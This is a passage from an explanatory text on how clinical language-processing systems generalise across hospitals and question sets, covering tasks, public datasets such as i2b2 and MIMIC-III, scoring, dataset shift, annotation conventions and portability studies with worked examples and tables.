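# Generalisation of clinical language systems across hospitals and question sets

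## What clinical language systems do and what it means for one to generalise

Clinical natural language processing is the use of software to extract information from the free text in patients' records. This text, called clinical notes, includes anything a clinician writes about a patient, such as discharge summaries, nursing notes, and radiology and pathology reports. Developers usually build the software on notes from one hospital or public dataset (the source), and others then apply it to notes from elsewhere (the target). Generalisation is how well the software performs on the target, where its scores are often lower than on the source.

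Kersloot, van Putten and colleagues (2020), in *Natural language processing algorithms for mapping clinical text fragments onto ontology concepts*, say that free text persists because the fixed fields in forms cannot capture every nuance of a patient's condition. Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun (2020), in *Clinical Reading Comprehension*, give an example of this terse writing, "For HTN control, pt was given HCTZ and lopressor", which means that the patient received hydrochlorothiazide and metoprolol, two blood-pressure drugs, to control hypertension.

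### Four tasks

A short invented note can serve to illustrate the main jobs.

> Mr. Alvarez, 61, ex-smoker, seen at Riverside Hospital on 3/14 for HTN. Denies chest pain. Started HCTZ 25mg daily and atenolol 50mg daily.

Finding entities, or named entity recognition, means marking the words that name something of medical interest and giving each a type. In the 2010 i2b2 challenge, a public competition for such software, the types were problems, treatments and tests, according to *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition*. Under this scheme, "HTN" and "chest pain" are problems and the two drugs are treatments. A further step is needed to record that the patient does not have chest pain.

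Classification assigns a whole note or patient to a category. *Heart disease risk factors detection from electronic health records* lists the five smoking categories in the 2006 i2b2 challenge as past smoker, current smoker, smoker, non-smoker and unknown. Under these categories, Mr. Alvarez is a past smoker.

De-identification removes details that could reveal who the patient is. The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) names 18 categories of these details. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008) lists the categories in a table. A system must remove "Alvarez", "Riverside Hospital" and "3/14", but it can keep the age, since the law restricts only ages over 89.

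An extractive question answering system takes a note and a question and marks the stretch of the note that answers it. Asked "What dose of hydrochlorothiazide is he on?", it should return something like "HCTZ 25mg daily". Yue and colleagues formally define the note as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ, and the answer as one continuous run of them, *c*ᵢ, …, *c*ᵢ₊ₖ. A system that fits this definition cannot return a dose that isn't in the note, join facts from two separate places, or report that the note has no answer.

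Hospitals have used some of these tasks far more than others. *Applying Natural Language Processing to Textual Data From Clinical Data Warehouses* (Bazoge, Morin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 194 studies published up to 2021 that used hospitals' own record collections. Of these, 112 extracted information, 51 classified patients or documents and two removed identifiers. The review's table of tasks does not list question answering.

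### Three kinds of system

A rule-based system applies patterns that people wrote by hand. The de-identification program of Neamatullah and colleagues scans a note line by line and compares its words with lists of known patients and staff, common names and places, clue words such as "Dr.", and ordinary English and medical vocabulary. When a word is both a surname and an ordinary word, the program uses context to decide, so it removes the name in "Dr. Young" but keeps "young man". Its recall (the share of real identifiers that it found) was 0.967 on the nursing notes used to refine its rules and about 0.943 on new nursing notes. Anyone can inspect and change such rules, and users can substitute local place names for notes from another region. Rules and word lists of this general kind made up 53% of the methods that Bazoge and colleagues counted.

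BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018, and its many descendants are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the network processes a large amount of unlabelled text with some words hidden, and adjusts its internal weights until it predicts the hidden words well. In fine-tuning, developers add a small output layer and continue training on labelled examples of one task. For entity extraction, the output layer assigns a type to each token. For question answering, it gives each token one score for being the start of the answer and another for being the end, and the best-scoring pair marks the answer. The network learns that "denies" means absence from the examples rather than from a written rule, and it also learns anything else in them that happens to predict the label. The pretraining text matters too. Yue and colleagues report that the original BERT was pretrained on some 3.3 billion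 words of Wikipedia and books, BioBERT on biomedical articles, and ClinicalBERT on about 50 million words of hospital notes.

A prompted large language model needs few labelled examples or none. The user writes an instruction in plain language and attaches the note, and the model generates the answer as text. This is called zero-shot prompting if the prompt includes no worked examples, and few-shot prompting if it includes a few. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* (Shankar, Sundar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies on breast cancer pathology reports, five of which used zero-shot prompting. The choice of model made a large difference. In one of the nine studies, GPT-4o reached 96.1% accuracy and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.0%. In *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026),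 open models repeated a manual chart review of patients' other illnesses at a hospital in Calgary. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, found nearly every condition (mean recall 0.97), but about six in ten of the conditions it reported were wrong (precision 0.4).

The last two kinds overlap. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, fine-tuned LLaMA models on annotated notes, much as one would fine-tune BERT, but wrote the task out as an instruction.

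### The public notes and where they come from

Two families of notes lie behind most of the research. The i2b2 centre (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) ran at the Partners HealthCare system in Boston from 2004 to 2014 with funding from the US National Institutes of Health, and it organised a series of competitions on de-identified notes. Harvard Medical School now looks after the competitions and their data under the name n2c2 (National NLP Clinical Challenges). These are some of the collections in n2c2's *Data Sets*:

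| Challenge | Task | Notes | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Obesity and related diseases | 1,237 discharge summaries | Partners |
| 2010 | Problems, tests, treatments and their relations | 349 training and 477 test reports | Partners, Beth Israel Deaconess, University of Pittsburgh |
| 2012 | Order and timing of events | 310 discharge summaries | Partners, Beth Israel Deaconess |
| 2014 | Identifiers; heart disease risk | 1,304 records of 296 patients | Partners |
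| 2018 | Medications and adverse drug events | 505 discharge summaries | MIMIC-III |

MIMIC-III, the other family, comes from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, describe records of 38,597 adults admitted to intensive care there between 2001 and 2012, plus several thousand newborns. The free text includes progress notes, discharge summaries and imaging reports. The patients were very sick. The adults' median age was 65.8, and 11.5% of adult admissions ended in death in the hospital.

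So the field's standard material is largely from Boston, and the two families overlap. The Beth Israel notes in the 2010 challenge came from MIMIC II, the predecessor of MIMIC-III, according to i2b2's *Announcement of Data Release and Call for Participation*. The public version no longer includes the Pittsburgh notes, which leaves 170 training and 256 test notes. The overlap matters whenever someone builds a system on one family and treats the other as new data. Hu and colleagues, for example, kept their i2b2 notes out of training to test on an unseen institution, but their training set included MIMIC-III notes, which come from one of the hospitals in the i2b2 set. Only 25 of the 1,413 training documents were MIMIC-III notes, so the effect was probably small.

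Privacy is the main reason there are so few such collections. Somebody has to find and remove every identifier, and Neamatullah and colleagues report that doctors managed about 18,000 words an hour. At that rate, one doctor would need nearly 19 hours for the 334,000 words of their development notes, and a person working alone found only 81% of the identifiers. Their software was faster and found more, but they judged it probably not accurate enough for open publication. Access therefore comes with conditions. For MIMIC-III, a researcher must complete a course on protecting human subjects and sign a data use agreement. Partners HealthCare's *Data Use and Confidentiality Agreement* for the i2b2 notes limits the user to one stated purpose, forbids passing the notes on without written consent, and requires the user to destroy or return them afterwards. Ethics boards can also withhold data altogether.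 For example, n2c2 does not release the 1,000 psychiatric notes of its 2016 challenge for outside research. Labelling notes also takes medical training, so researchers cannot give the work to anonymous online workers, as they do with Wikipedia text.

### Scoring an answer

The usual scores for extractive question answering come from *SQuAD* (2016), a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". If precision *P* is the share of the predicted words that also occur in the reference, and recall *R* is the share of the reference words that occur in the prediction, then

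F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose an annotator marked "Started HCTZ 25mg daily" as the answer to the question about Mr. Alvarez's dose, and a system returned "HCTZ 25mg daily and atenolol". The two are not identical, so EM is 0. They share three words, out of five in the system's answer (*P* = 0.6) and four in the annotator's (*R* = 0.75). F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / 1.35, or 0.67.

A system that returned only "25mg daily", which is all a doctor would need, would have *P* = 1 and *R* = 0.5, so its F1 would also be 0.67. An answer with the wrong drug, "atenolol 50mg daily", would still score 0.29 because it shares the word "daily" with the reference. If a question has several reference answers, the score uses the best match, and the final F1 is the average over questions. People also score below 100 on these measures. On *SQuAD*'s test questions, one person's answers scored 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1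 against other people's, mostly because people differed in which inessential words they included.

Scores for entity finding count entities rather than words. Hu and colleagues use two standards. An exact match needs the right type and boundaries, while a relaxed match needs the right type and some overlap with the annotator's entity. If a system marks "pain" where the annotator marked "chest pain", and gives it the right type, the result is only a relaxed match. In classification, each class has its own precision and recall.

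### What a random split assumes

To score a system, developers need examples it did not train on. They usually shuffle a dataset and hold out a fixed fraction for testing. *Splytters* (2026), which presents a software library for creating harder splits, still describes this as the default.

Testing on a random split assumes that the training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution *P*(*x*, *y*) that produces the source data, where *x* is the input (a note, with a question if there is one) and *y* is the correct output. If they are, the average test score is a fair estimate of the score to expect on further draws from *P*. Data from a different hospital follow some other distribution *Q*, so the test score does not guarantee performance there.

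*How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020) points out that when data are split at random, any correlation in the training part will also hold approximately in the test part. A system can therefore score well by relying on an accidental correlation. If one hospital's diabetes clinic opens every note with the same stock phrase, a classifier that detects the phrase will look as if it detects diabetes.

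In clinical data, the training and test records may not even be independent. The 2014 i2b2 collection has more than four records per patient, so splitting it randomly by record would put the same patients in both the training and test sets. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) found in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that, for language tasks in general, even splits designed to be as hard as possible often underestimate the error on newly collected text from the same domain, so differences between hospitals are not the only problem.

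### Generalisation, portability and external validation

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call an evaluation internal when it uses the same data, or the same data source, as development. A random split is internal, and they object to researchers describing its two halves as independent. External validation, as they use the term, requires a different sample, which may still come from a similar population. Claims about new hospitals require a stricter form of external validation, which tests the finished system on data from a site that played no part in building it.

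Such tests are uncommon. Of the 77 clinical language studies that Kersloot and colleagues reviewed, 68 had no external validation. Twenty-three studies claimed that their algorithm was generalisable, but only five of these had tested the claim by external validation. More recent work on large language models is not obviously better. Only one of the nine studies reviewed by Shankar and colleagues included an external test, and it used 53 reports.

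Portability is different from generalisation, though people often confuse the two. *Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions* defines it as the ability to deploy an existing system in a new environment and get "similar enough" results after proper refinement. Because the definition includes refinement, portability is partly about the work needed to adapt a system. *Multicenter Validation of Natural Language Processing Algorithms* describes a rule-based system for hip-replacement notes that was moved from the Mayo Clinic to hospitals in Michigan and Iowa. It performed well at both, and local corrections improved it further. The move required surgical knowledge, data engineering and language-processing skill, and institutional policies affected how long it took.

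*Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry* describes a BERT-type model for heart surgery notes that was trained at a main campus and applied to other hospitals without further training. It found no significant difference in F1 between the main campus and the other hospitals. This is true generalisation, but of a limited kind, because all the hospitals belonged to one health system.

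A system can also be portable but take considerable work to adapt. For a rule-based system that reads brain-scan reports, *A validated natural language processing algorithm for brain imaging phenotypes* estimates that a new type of report would require a new lexicon and some new rules. A machine-learning replacement would require new examples labelled by experts.

### What can change in a new setting

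Clinical notes can differ between institutions. In *Quality assessment of functional status documentation*, two of three institutions relied heavily on standard assessment instruments to record how well patients managed daily activities, and the third showed no sign of using them. A program that searches for an instrument's name and score would find nothing in the third institution's notes.

The questions can change while the notes stay the same. A system trained to find doses may be asked why the patient is taking the drug, or asked about the dose in words that never appeared in the training questions. Much of the training material makes this likely, since emrQA, the first large set of questions on clinical notes, was made by filling in templates.

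What counts as a correct answer can also change. *Pooling annotated corpora for clinical concept extraction* combined i2b2 notes with notes from the Mayo Clinic. The i2b2 annotators had marked "problems", whereas Mayo's had followed their own guidelines and marked signs and symptoms separately from disorders. Merging the two Mayo classes makes the labels match, but the two groups may still have differed over which mentions to mark and where a phrase ends. A system trained on i2b2 annotations could therefore lose points on Mayo notes even when it identified the concepts correctly.

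## Dataset shift: the ways in which two clinical datasets can differ

Dataset shift is any difference between the source and target data in the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs. With *P* for the source and *Q* for the target as before, there is dataset shift whenever

*P*(*x*, *y*) ≠ *Q*(*x*, *y*).

The term "dataset shift" comes from *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), a collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, recommended the term after finding six other names in use for the same idea.

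This definition describes only the data and leaves open whether any system performs worse. Doctors may know a different definition. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) say that dataset shift occurs when a system underperforms because its development data don't match the data it is used on. On this wording, a mismatch that does no harm doesn't count as dataset shift, and "shift causes failure" is true by definition. With the neutral definition, evidence can answer whether shift causes failure.

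### Three factors in question answering

In question answering, where the input is a note and a question, the chain rule of probability splits the joint distribution into three factors:

*p*(note, question, answer) = *p*(note) × *p*(question | note) × *p*(answer | note, question).

The first factor is how often each kind of note appears. The second is which questions people ask about a given note, and how they word them. The third is which answer counts as correct for a given note and question. The equation holds for any dataset, so two datasets that differ must differ in at least one factor.

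The invented note about Mr. Alvarez, who started "HCTZ 25mg daily", can illustrate three kinds of shift. Note shift occurs if the target hospital's notes are mostly intensive care notes full of unlabelled numbers. Question shift occurs if the questions change from asking for the dose to asking why he takes the drug. Answer shift occurs if annotators at the target mark "25mg" as the answer where annotators at the source marked "HCTZ 25mg daily".

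A difference in question counts between two datasets doesn't establish question shift, because the counts also depend on which notes each dataset contains. If heart patients' notes attract questions about the heart, and the target dataset has more heart patients, heart questions will be more common there even if people ask exactly the same things about any given note. To detect question shift, one would have to compare the questions asked about similar notes.

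Experiments seldom change only one factor. In *CLIFT*, Pal (2023) took systems trained on emrQA and tested them on new questions about MIMIC-III notes. The questions used emrQA's templates and a few new ones, so the intended difference is mostly in the notes. But Pal also selected records by keywords for topics such as smoking and cancer, and a different team checked the answers, so the other two factors may have changed too.

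A classification task asks the same question of every note, so the middle factor drops out and only note shift and answer shift remain.

### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

In the general machine learning literature, researchers split the joint distribution as *P*(*y* | *x*)*P*(*x*) or as *P*(*x* | *y*)*P*(*y*), and name a shift after the part that changes. They do not treat questions separately.

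| Name | What changes | What stays fixed | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | *P*(*x*) | *P*(*y* \| *x*) | Intensive care notes replace discharge summaries |
| Prevalence shift (also label shift or prior probability shift) | *P*(*y*) | *P*(*x* \| *y*) | Fewer patients have pneumonia |
| Concept shift | *P*(*y* \| *x*) | *P*(*x*) | Psychiatrists redefine autism |

Tamang, Humbert-Droz and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Considerations for Developing Clinical Natural Language Processing Systems*, describe how much notes can differ even within one hospital, which can cause covariate shift. Discharge summaries usually have complete sentences and clear sections. Progress notes from intensive care often pack a great deal into one or two ungrammatical sentences, with unlabelled figures that could be vital signs or ventilator settings. In question answering, note shift and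 question shift are both covariate shift, provided that the answer factor does not change.

The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson and colleagues, gives clinical examples of the other two. Neural networks that looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays did poorly at outside hospitals with different pneumonia rates, even when the developers had pooled training data from several sites. Concept shift occurred when DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American psychiatric manual, merged autism, Asperger syndrome and related conditions into one diagnosis, so a note that describes the same child in the same words may now need a different label. Changes in blood tests can also cause concept shift. Older tests for troponin, a heart protein, were positive almost only in heart attacks, while newer, more sensitive tests are positive in many other situations,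 so "troponin positive" in a note is now weaker evidence of a heart attack.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues restrict covariate shift to problems where the input determines the label, and prevalence shift to problems where the label causes the input. Medical diagnosis is their example of the second, since a disease causes its symptoms. Clinical language processing includes both kinds of problem. When an annotator marks "25mg" as a dose, the text determines the label. If the label is whether the patient actually has pneumonia, the disease shaped what the doctor wrote.

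By Bayes' rule, *P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*x* | *y*)*P*(*y*) / *P*(*x*), so when a disease becomes rarer, a patient with an ambiguous note is less likely to have it. For example, a patient whose report includes "cannot exclude pneumonia" is less likely to have pneumonia at a hospital that sees little of it. If the task is to extract a dose that the note plainly states, a change in prevalence affects only the mix of notes, and the correct answer for each note stays the same.

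It can also be hard to tell from the records which shift has happened. The supplement reports that after US Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and new payment groups, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, while the recorded death rate among these patients fell. A disease is unlikely to almost triple overnight, and the lower death rate suggests that hospitals had begun to give the label to milder cases, which is concept shift. In a table of diagnoses, however, the rise looks like prevalence shift.

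Several parts can also change together. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert made by Epic Systems because it was raising false alarms. The pandemic had changed both who was in the hospital and how strongly a fever pointed to bacterial sepsis. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such combined shifts were rarer than the others and impossible to solve. Their rarity is doubtful for clinical text, where a new hospital usually brings different patients, different writing habits and, if anyone has labelled the notes, different annotators.

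### What a fall in prevalence does to a score

A difference in prevalence can ruin a system's score even if the system classifies each kind of patient just as it did before. Suppose a classifier reads the notes of 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals to find those with some condition. At the first hospital 20% of patients have the condition, and at the second 2% do. At both, the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90, so it flags 90% of the patients who have the condition, and a specificity of 0.95, so it correctly leaves 95% of the others unflagged.

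| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Missed | 20 | 2 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 49 |
| Precision | 180 / 220 = 0.82 | 18 / 67 = 0.27 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.95 |

At the first hospital about four flags in five are right, and at the second about one in four. The false alarms have hardly increased, but there are now far fewer true cases to set against them. In general, with sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and prevalence *π*,

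precision = *sπ* / (*sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*)).

Accuracy goes up slightly because most patients are now easy negatives. Accuracy alone would suggest that the classifier generalised very well, and F1 alone that it had broken, although the classifier itself has not changed. The second hospital still has a problem, because staff would have to check 67 records to find 18 patients. Restoring the old precision at the same sensitivity would require no more than four false alarms among the 980 unaffected patients, a specificity of about 0.996.

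The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, but they may not. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports an F1 of 0.831 in the development setting and 0.653 at a hospital that used the system. The share of abnormal X-rays was 48.4% in the training data and 27.9% at the hospital. If precision and recall were both 0.831 in development, and the development test had the same share of abnormal images as the training data, the lower prevalence alone would reduce F1 to about 0.74, which is roughly half of the fall. Some of the rest probably comes from a different mix of abnormalities. Many of the missed cases were rib and collarbone fractures, which made up under half a percent of the training examples. The hospital's radiologists also had clinical information that the system did not, so they may have judged the same image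 differently, which would be answer shift.

### Does shift cause failure?

The usual argument is that a system trained on the source data will do worse on the target data because the two datasets differ.

The first premise is nearly always true, since any two hospitals differ in something, if only the headings in their notes. It therefore gives little support to the conclusion, which also requires that the system learned something that is wrong for the inputs it will now receive.

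Suppose first that only the inputs change, and let *e*(*x*) be the chance that the system is wrong on input *x*. Its error rate is the sum of *P*(*x*)*e*(*x*) over all inputs at the source, and the sum of *Q*(*x*)*e*(*x*) at the target. The difference between the two is

Σ [*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)] *e*(*x*).

A change of inputs lowers accuracy when it raises the share of inputs that the system gets wrong more often. For example, a system that is right on 95% of discharge summaries and 70% of intensive care notes would score 92.5% on a source dataset with nine summaries to every intensive care note. It would score 82.5% on an even mix and 95% on summaries alone, which is higher than its score on the source dataset.

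If *e*(*x*) is zero everywhere, no change of inputs can cause errors. Suppose two programs find a drug's name and return the dose after it. One recognises milligrams, micrograms and insulin units, and the other recognises only milligrams. Both are perfect on source notes where every dose is in milligrams, so their source scores are identical. At a diabetes clinic, the first is still perfect, but the second misses every insulin dose. To withstand any change of inputs, a program's rule must be correct over the whole range of inputs, including those the source never contained.

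Statisticians describe this in terms of true and misspecified models. In the preface to their collection, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues summarise a chapter by Amos Storkey: covariate shift is not an issue if a model of *P*(*y* | *x*) is true, but the approach fails if it isn't. In another chapter, Takafumi Kanamori and Hidetoshi Shimodaira consider models too simple to express the real relationship. Fitting such a model gives the best compromise for the source inputs, which may be a poor one for the target. With enough data, weighting each training example by *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*) corrects this, though it makes the estimates noisier. But weighting cannot supply examples of insulin doses if the source data had none, and missing examples are probably the bigger worry for large neural networks, which can express very complicated rules.

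The best decision for every input stays the same under covariate shift, because *P*(*y* | *x*) stays fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe a case of covariate shift in which the best possible boundary between two classes moves, but the example doesn't meet their own definition. Each class has its own bell curve of inputs, and one curve moves closer to the other, which changes *P*(*y* | *x*).

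Answer shift is the case where harm is unavoidable. Suppose that for a share *d* of inputs, source and target annotators would mark different answers to the same question about the same note. A system that gives one answer per input can match at most one of them on each of these inputs, so its error rates under the two sets of labels, measured on the same inputs, must add up to at least *d*. If the annotators differ on 10% of inputs, a system that matches the source labels perfectly scores at most 90% against the target labels. More source data will not remove this limit. The solution is to include the annotation convention in the input, for instance by stating it in a prompt.

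### Annotation conventions

An annotation convention is a rule for deciding what counts as a correct label or answer span. The i2b2 and Mayo Clinic annotators followed different conventions. When two datasets differ in this way, *p*(answer | note, question) differs between them even if doctors at both hospitals write and mean the same things.

Clinical datasets commonly differ in how they are annotated. *MedPath* (2025), a project to link medical corpora, points out that each older corpus tied its labels to a single medical vocabulary and had its own rules for where a marked phrase begins and ends, which makes results hard to compare. Conventions can also change within a project. In *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (2025), agreement between annotators on detailed labels had an F1 of 0.532 in a pilot and 0.701 on a later set of notes, after the team refined its guidelines.

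### Negation in four corpora

The most thorough study of these effects in clinical text concerns negation, the task of deciding whether a note records that a patient does *not* have something, as in "Denies chest pain". Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014) argued in *Negation's Not Solved* that researchers had been tuning systems to one corpus at a time and mistaking this for a general solution. The task looked easy because NegEx, a well-known early program, does it with simple patterns built around words such as "no", and most published systems had F1 scores above 90.

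They compared four corpora:

| Corpus | Text | What annotators marked | Negated share (test set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP | Mayo Clinic radiology notes, Group Health breast cancer notes | Six groups of terms, mostly as they appear in a standard medical vocabulary | 4.2% |
| i2b2 2010 | Reports from Boston and Pittsburgh hospitals, mostly discharge summaries | Problems only, as whole phrases | 19.5% |
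| MiPACQ | Online medical articles, doctors' questions, Mayo Clinic colon cancer notes | 17 groups of terms, usually short phrases | 9.2% |
| NegEx Test Set | Selected sentences from 120 Pittsburgh reports | Findings, symptoms and diseases, as whole phrases or clauses | 20.7% |

Annotation conventions also differ subtly between datasets. In "her shortness of breath and coughing resolved", the i2b2 rules include "her" in the entity, while MiPACQ's annotators usually left such words out. In the NegEx Test Set, the whole statement "Right ventricular function is normal" is one entity. The rules on negation differ too. Under the i2b2 rules, "afebrile" (without fever) is an absent problem because that is what the doctor meant. The other three corpora require a separate negating word such as "no", so "afebrile" does not count as negated.

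Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on each corpus in turn and tested it on all of them. It used the words near the entity, a list of negating phrases and the grammar of the sentence. They gave it the annotators' own entities, so that it had only to decide whether each one was negated. They also ran an unmodified version of NegEx. These are the F1 scores, with training and testing on the same corpus in italics:

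| Trained on | SHARP | i2b2 | MiPACQ | NegEx Test Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx rules, no training | 62.3 | 82.1 | 71.3 | 95.3 |
| SHARP | *93.5* | 80.7 | 61.2 | 87.3 |
| i2b2 | 74.7 | *93.6* | 71.9 | 95.4 |
| MiPACQ | 72.9 | 82.6 | *73.6* | 59.3 |
| NegEx Test Set | 58.6 | 81.1 | 70.6 | – |
| All three other corpora | 79.0 | 83.9 | 69.1 | 69.9 |

On SHARP and i2b2, classifiers trained on other datasets score at least nine points lower than the one trained on that dataset. On MiPACQ, all the classifiers score relatively low, and the i2b2 classifier does about as well as MiPACQ's own. The i2b2 classifier scores slightly higher on the NegEx Test Set than on i2b2, but this is less impressive than it seems because both datasets include reports from the same Pittsburgh medical centre. Sharing a hospital doesn't guarantee good performance, though. SHARP and MiPACQ both contain Mayo Clinic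 notes, yet the MiPACQ classifier reached only 72.9 on SHARP.

Wu and colleagues list annotation guidelines, the kinds of entity, the amount of data and the surrounding language as possible causes of the drops, and write that "none completely explains the phenomenon." They ruled out corpus size as the main reason for i2b2's usefulness, because training on a fifth of its data worked about as well on outside corpora as training on all of it, although scores on i2b2 itself kept rising with more data. Corpora with similar annotation guidelines did not produce classifiers that behaved alike. The language had more in common than one might expect, since a nearby "no" was among the strongest clues in every corpus. However, note shift made "denies", a useful clue in three corpora, nearly useless in SHARP, because radiologists do not report conversations with patients.

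Prevalence probably explains some of the drop in F1 too. If the i2b2 classifier had equal precision and recall on its own corpus and kept the same sensitivity and specificity on SHARP, the smaller share of negated entities in SHARP would by itself lower its F1 from 93.6 to about 82. The measured score was 74.7, so prevalence could account for more than half of that drop. It doesn't explain the result in the other direction. By the same reasoning, i2b2's higher prevalence should have raised the SHARP classifier's F1 to about 96, but it scored 80.7. The SHARP figures are also uncertain because the SHARP test set has only 48 negated entities.

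Wu and colleagues counted 299 entities covered by the "afebrile" rule, where the negation is built into the word or abbreviation, among 3,609 negated i2b2 entities. A system that missed all 299 and was otherwise perfect would have an F1 of about 96. This rule could therefore lower F1 by roughly 4 points at most, while the outside classifiers fell short of the local one by 11 to 13. Other differences in the guidelines may have lowered scores more, but Wu and colleagues could not measure them directly, because nobody had annotated the same notes under two sets of rules. Each project had reported high agreement among its own annotators, but that shows only that they applied their own rules consistently.

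The classifier is old, but the problem persists in later tools. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* tested two of them, NegBio and NegBERT, on radiology reports and found both unsuitable for use without further training or modelling.

### Telling a different convention from a real error

More recent studies have re-examined outputs scored as errors to check whether they were wrong. Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction*, did this for CLIP, a set of MIMIC-III discharge summaries in which annotators labelled the sentences that call for action after the patient goes home. One of CLIP's rules gives every sentence under the heading "Discharge instructions" the label for patient instructions. A sentence there telling the patient to stop taking Lasix, a diuretic, often has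 only that label. If a language model correctly labels the sentence as a medication change too, the extra label is counted as a false positive.

GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.405 on the medication category, against 0.668 for a BERT model fine-tuned on CLIP. The fine-tuned model could learn the heading rule from thousands of labelled sentences, which may explain part of its lead. Dalmia and colleagues describe the pattern without counting cases, so how much it explains is unknown. They also found inconsistent labels, which a system cannot learn as it can a convention. In one summary, annotators labelled a sentence about antibiotics continued in hospital as a medication follow-up, but not a similar sentence about aspirin. Some errors came from the models rather than the labels, such as missing that a patient who has started warfarin will need regular blood tests.

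*Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) similarly reports that, when filling in forms from dictated notes, the model often found relevant facts but put them in fields that the annotators seldom used or reserved for narrower cases.

Other studies did count errors in the reference labels, and their results vary widely. In *Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction* (Vedula, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), two medical students reviewed samples of the model's errors in finding symptoms, drugs and diseases. The reference label was wrong in 82% of the false positives for symptoms, 63% for drugs and 73% for diseases, but in only 2%, 21% and 4% of the false negatives. The annotators had evidently missed many entities and invented few, so measured precision was too low while measured recall was about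 right. Both students were also authors of the paper and compared the model's label with the reference, which may have made them more likely to favour the model.

The results are less favourable to the model in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026). A cancer specialist reviewed the 78 of 1,664 answers that an automatic grader had marked wrong. Fifteen were correct, so discounting the grader's mistakes would have improved the score slightly. The other 63 did contain errors, of which 48 were clinically significant and 15 had no clinical importance.

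Sometimes a case has no right answer. In *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, GPT-5 and a panel of people each scored 200 patients on a standard index of coexisting illnesses, and they disagreed on 51. On review, GPT-5 was judged correct in a third of the disagreements and the panel in 43%, while nearly a quarter could not be settled. Giving the models written guidelines, which ought to bring their convention closer to the panel's, reduced disagreements from 55 to 43 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B but increased them from 51 to 61 for GPT-5.

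In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, the model's error count depended on the definition of long-term care. At the University of Maryland's hospitals, the model wrongly flagged 21 patients as living in long-term care, six of whom lived in retirement or independent senior housing. It is up to the hospital whether such housing counts as long-term care. The researchers revised the prompt before testing the model at Johns Hopkins, where 35 apparent false positives turned out to be mistakes by the human reviewers.

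Reviews like these have their own bias. A reviewer who looks only at disagreements can raise the system's score but never lower it, because the reviewer never sees cases where the system and the reference label agree but are both wrong. A fairer method, for which Wu and colleagues lacked the data, is to have annotators label the same target notes under both the source's rules and the target's. The gap between the two sets of labels would measure the difference in convention, and the system's errors against the source-rule labels would show how well it performs on the new notes.

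## How notes differ between hospitals and what this does to performance

Even if annotators at two hospitals followed identical rules, a system could do worse at the second because the notes differ. The differences range from punctuation to which documents reach the system. Many do little harm, but a few can lower a score from near 100 to zero.

### Words, abbreviations and punctuation

Echocardiogram reports, which describe ultrasound scans of the heart, make a fairly clean test because cardiologists everywhere measure much the same things. Adekkanattu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Portability of an NLP System for Processing Echocardiograms*, took a rule-based program that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had built for these reports. They ran it without any changes at Weill Cornell Medicine, the Mayo Clinic and Northwestern Medicine, and on reports from MIMIC-III.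 The program looks for a term from its dictionary, then for a number or a word such as "mild", and then for a known pattern that links the two. Installing it took no more than a day at each centre. Reviewers then checked its output against samples of 200 reports. These are some of the F1 scores, out of 100:

| Finding | Weill Cornell | Mayo | Northwestern | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic valve regurgitation (leaking) | 98 | 90 | 95 | 93 |
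| Left atrium size | 99 | 97 | 96 | 91 |
| Ejection fraction | 99 | 71 | 99 | 95 |
| Aortic valve stenosis (narrowing) | 94 | 49 | 96 | 90 |
| Left ventricular dimension, end of diastole | 100 | 0 | 44 | 0 |
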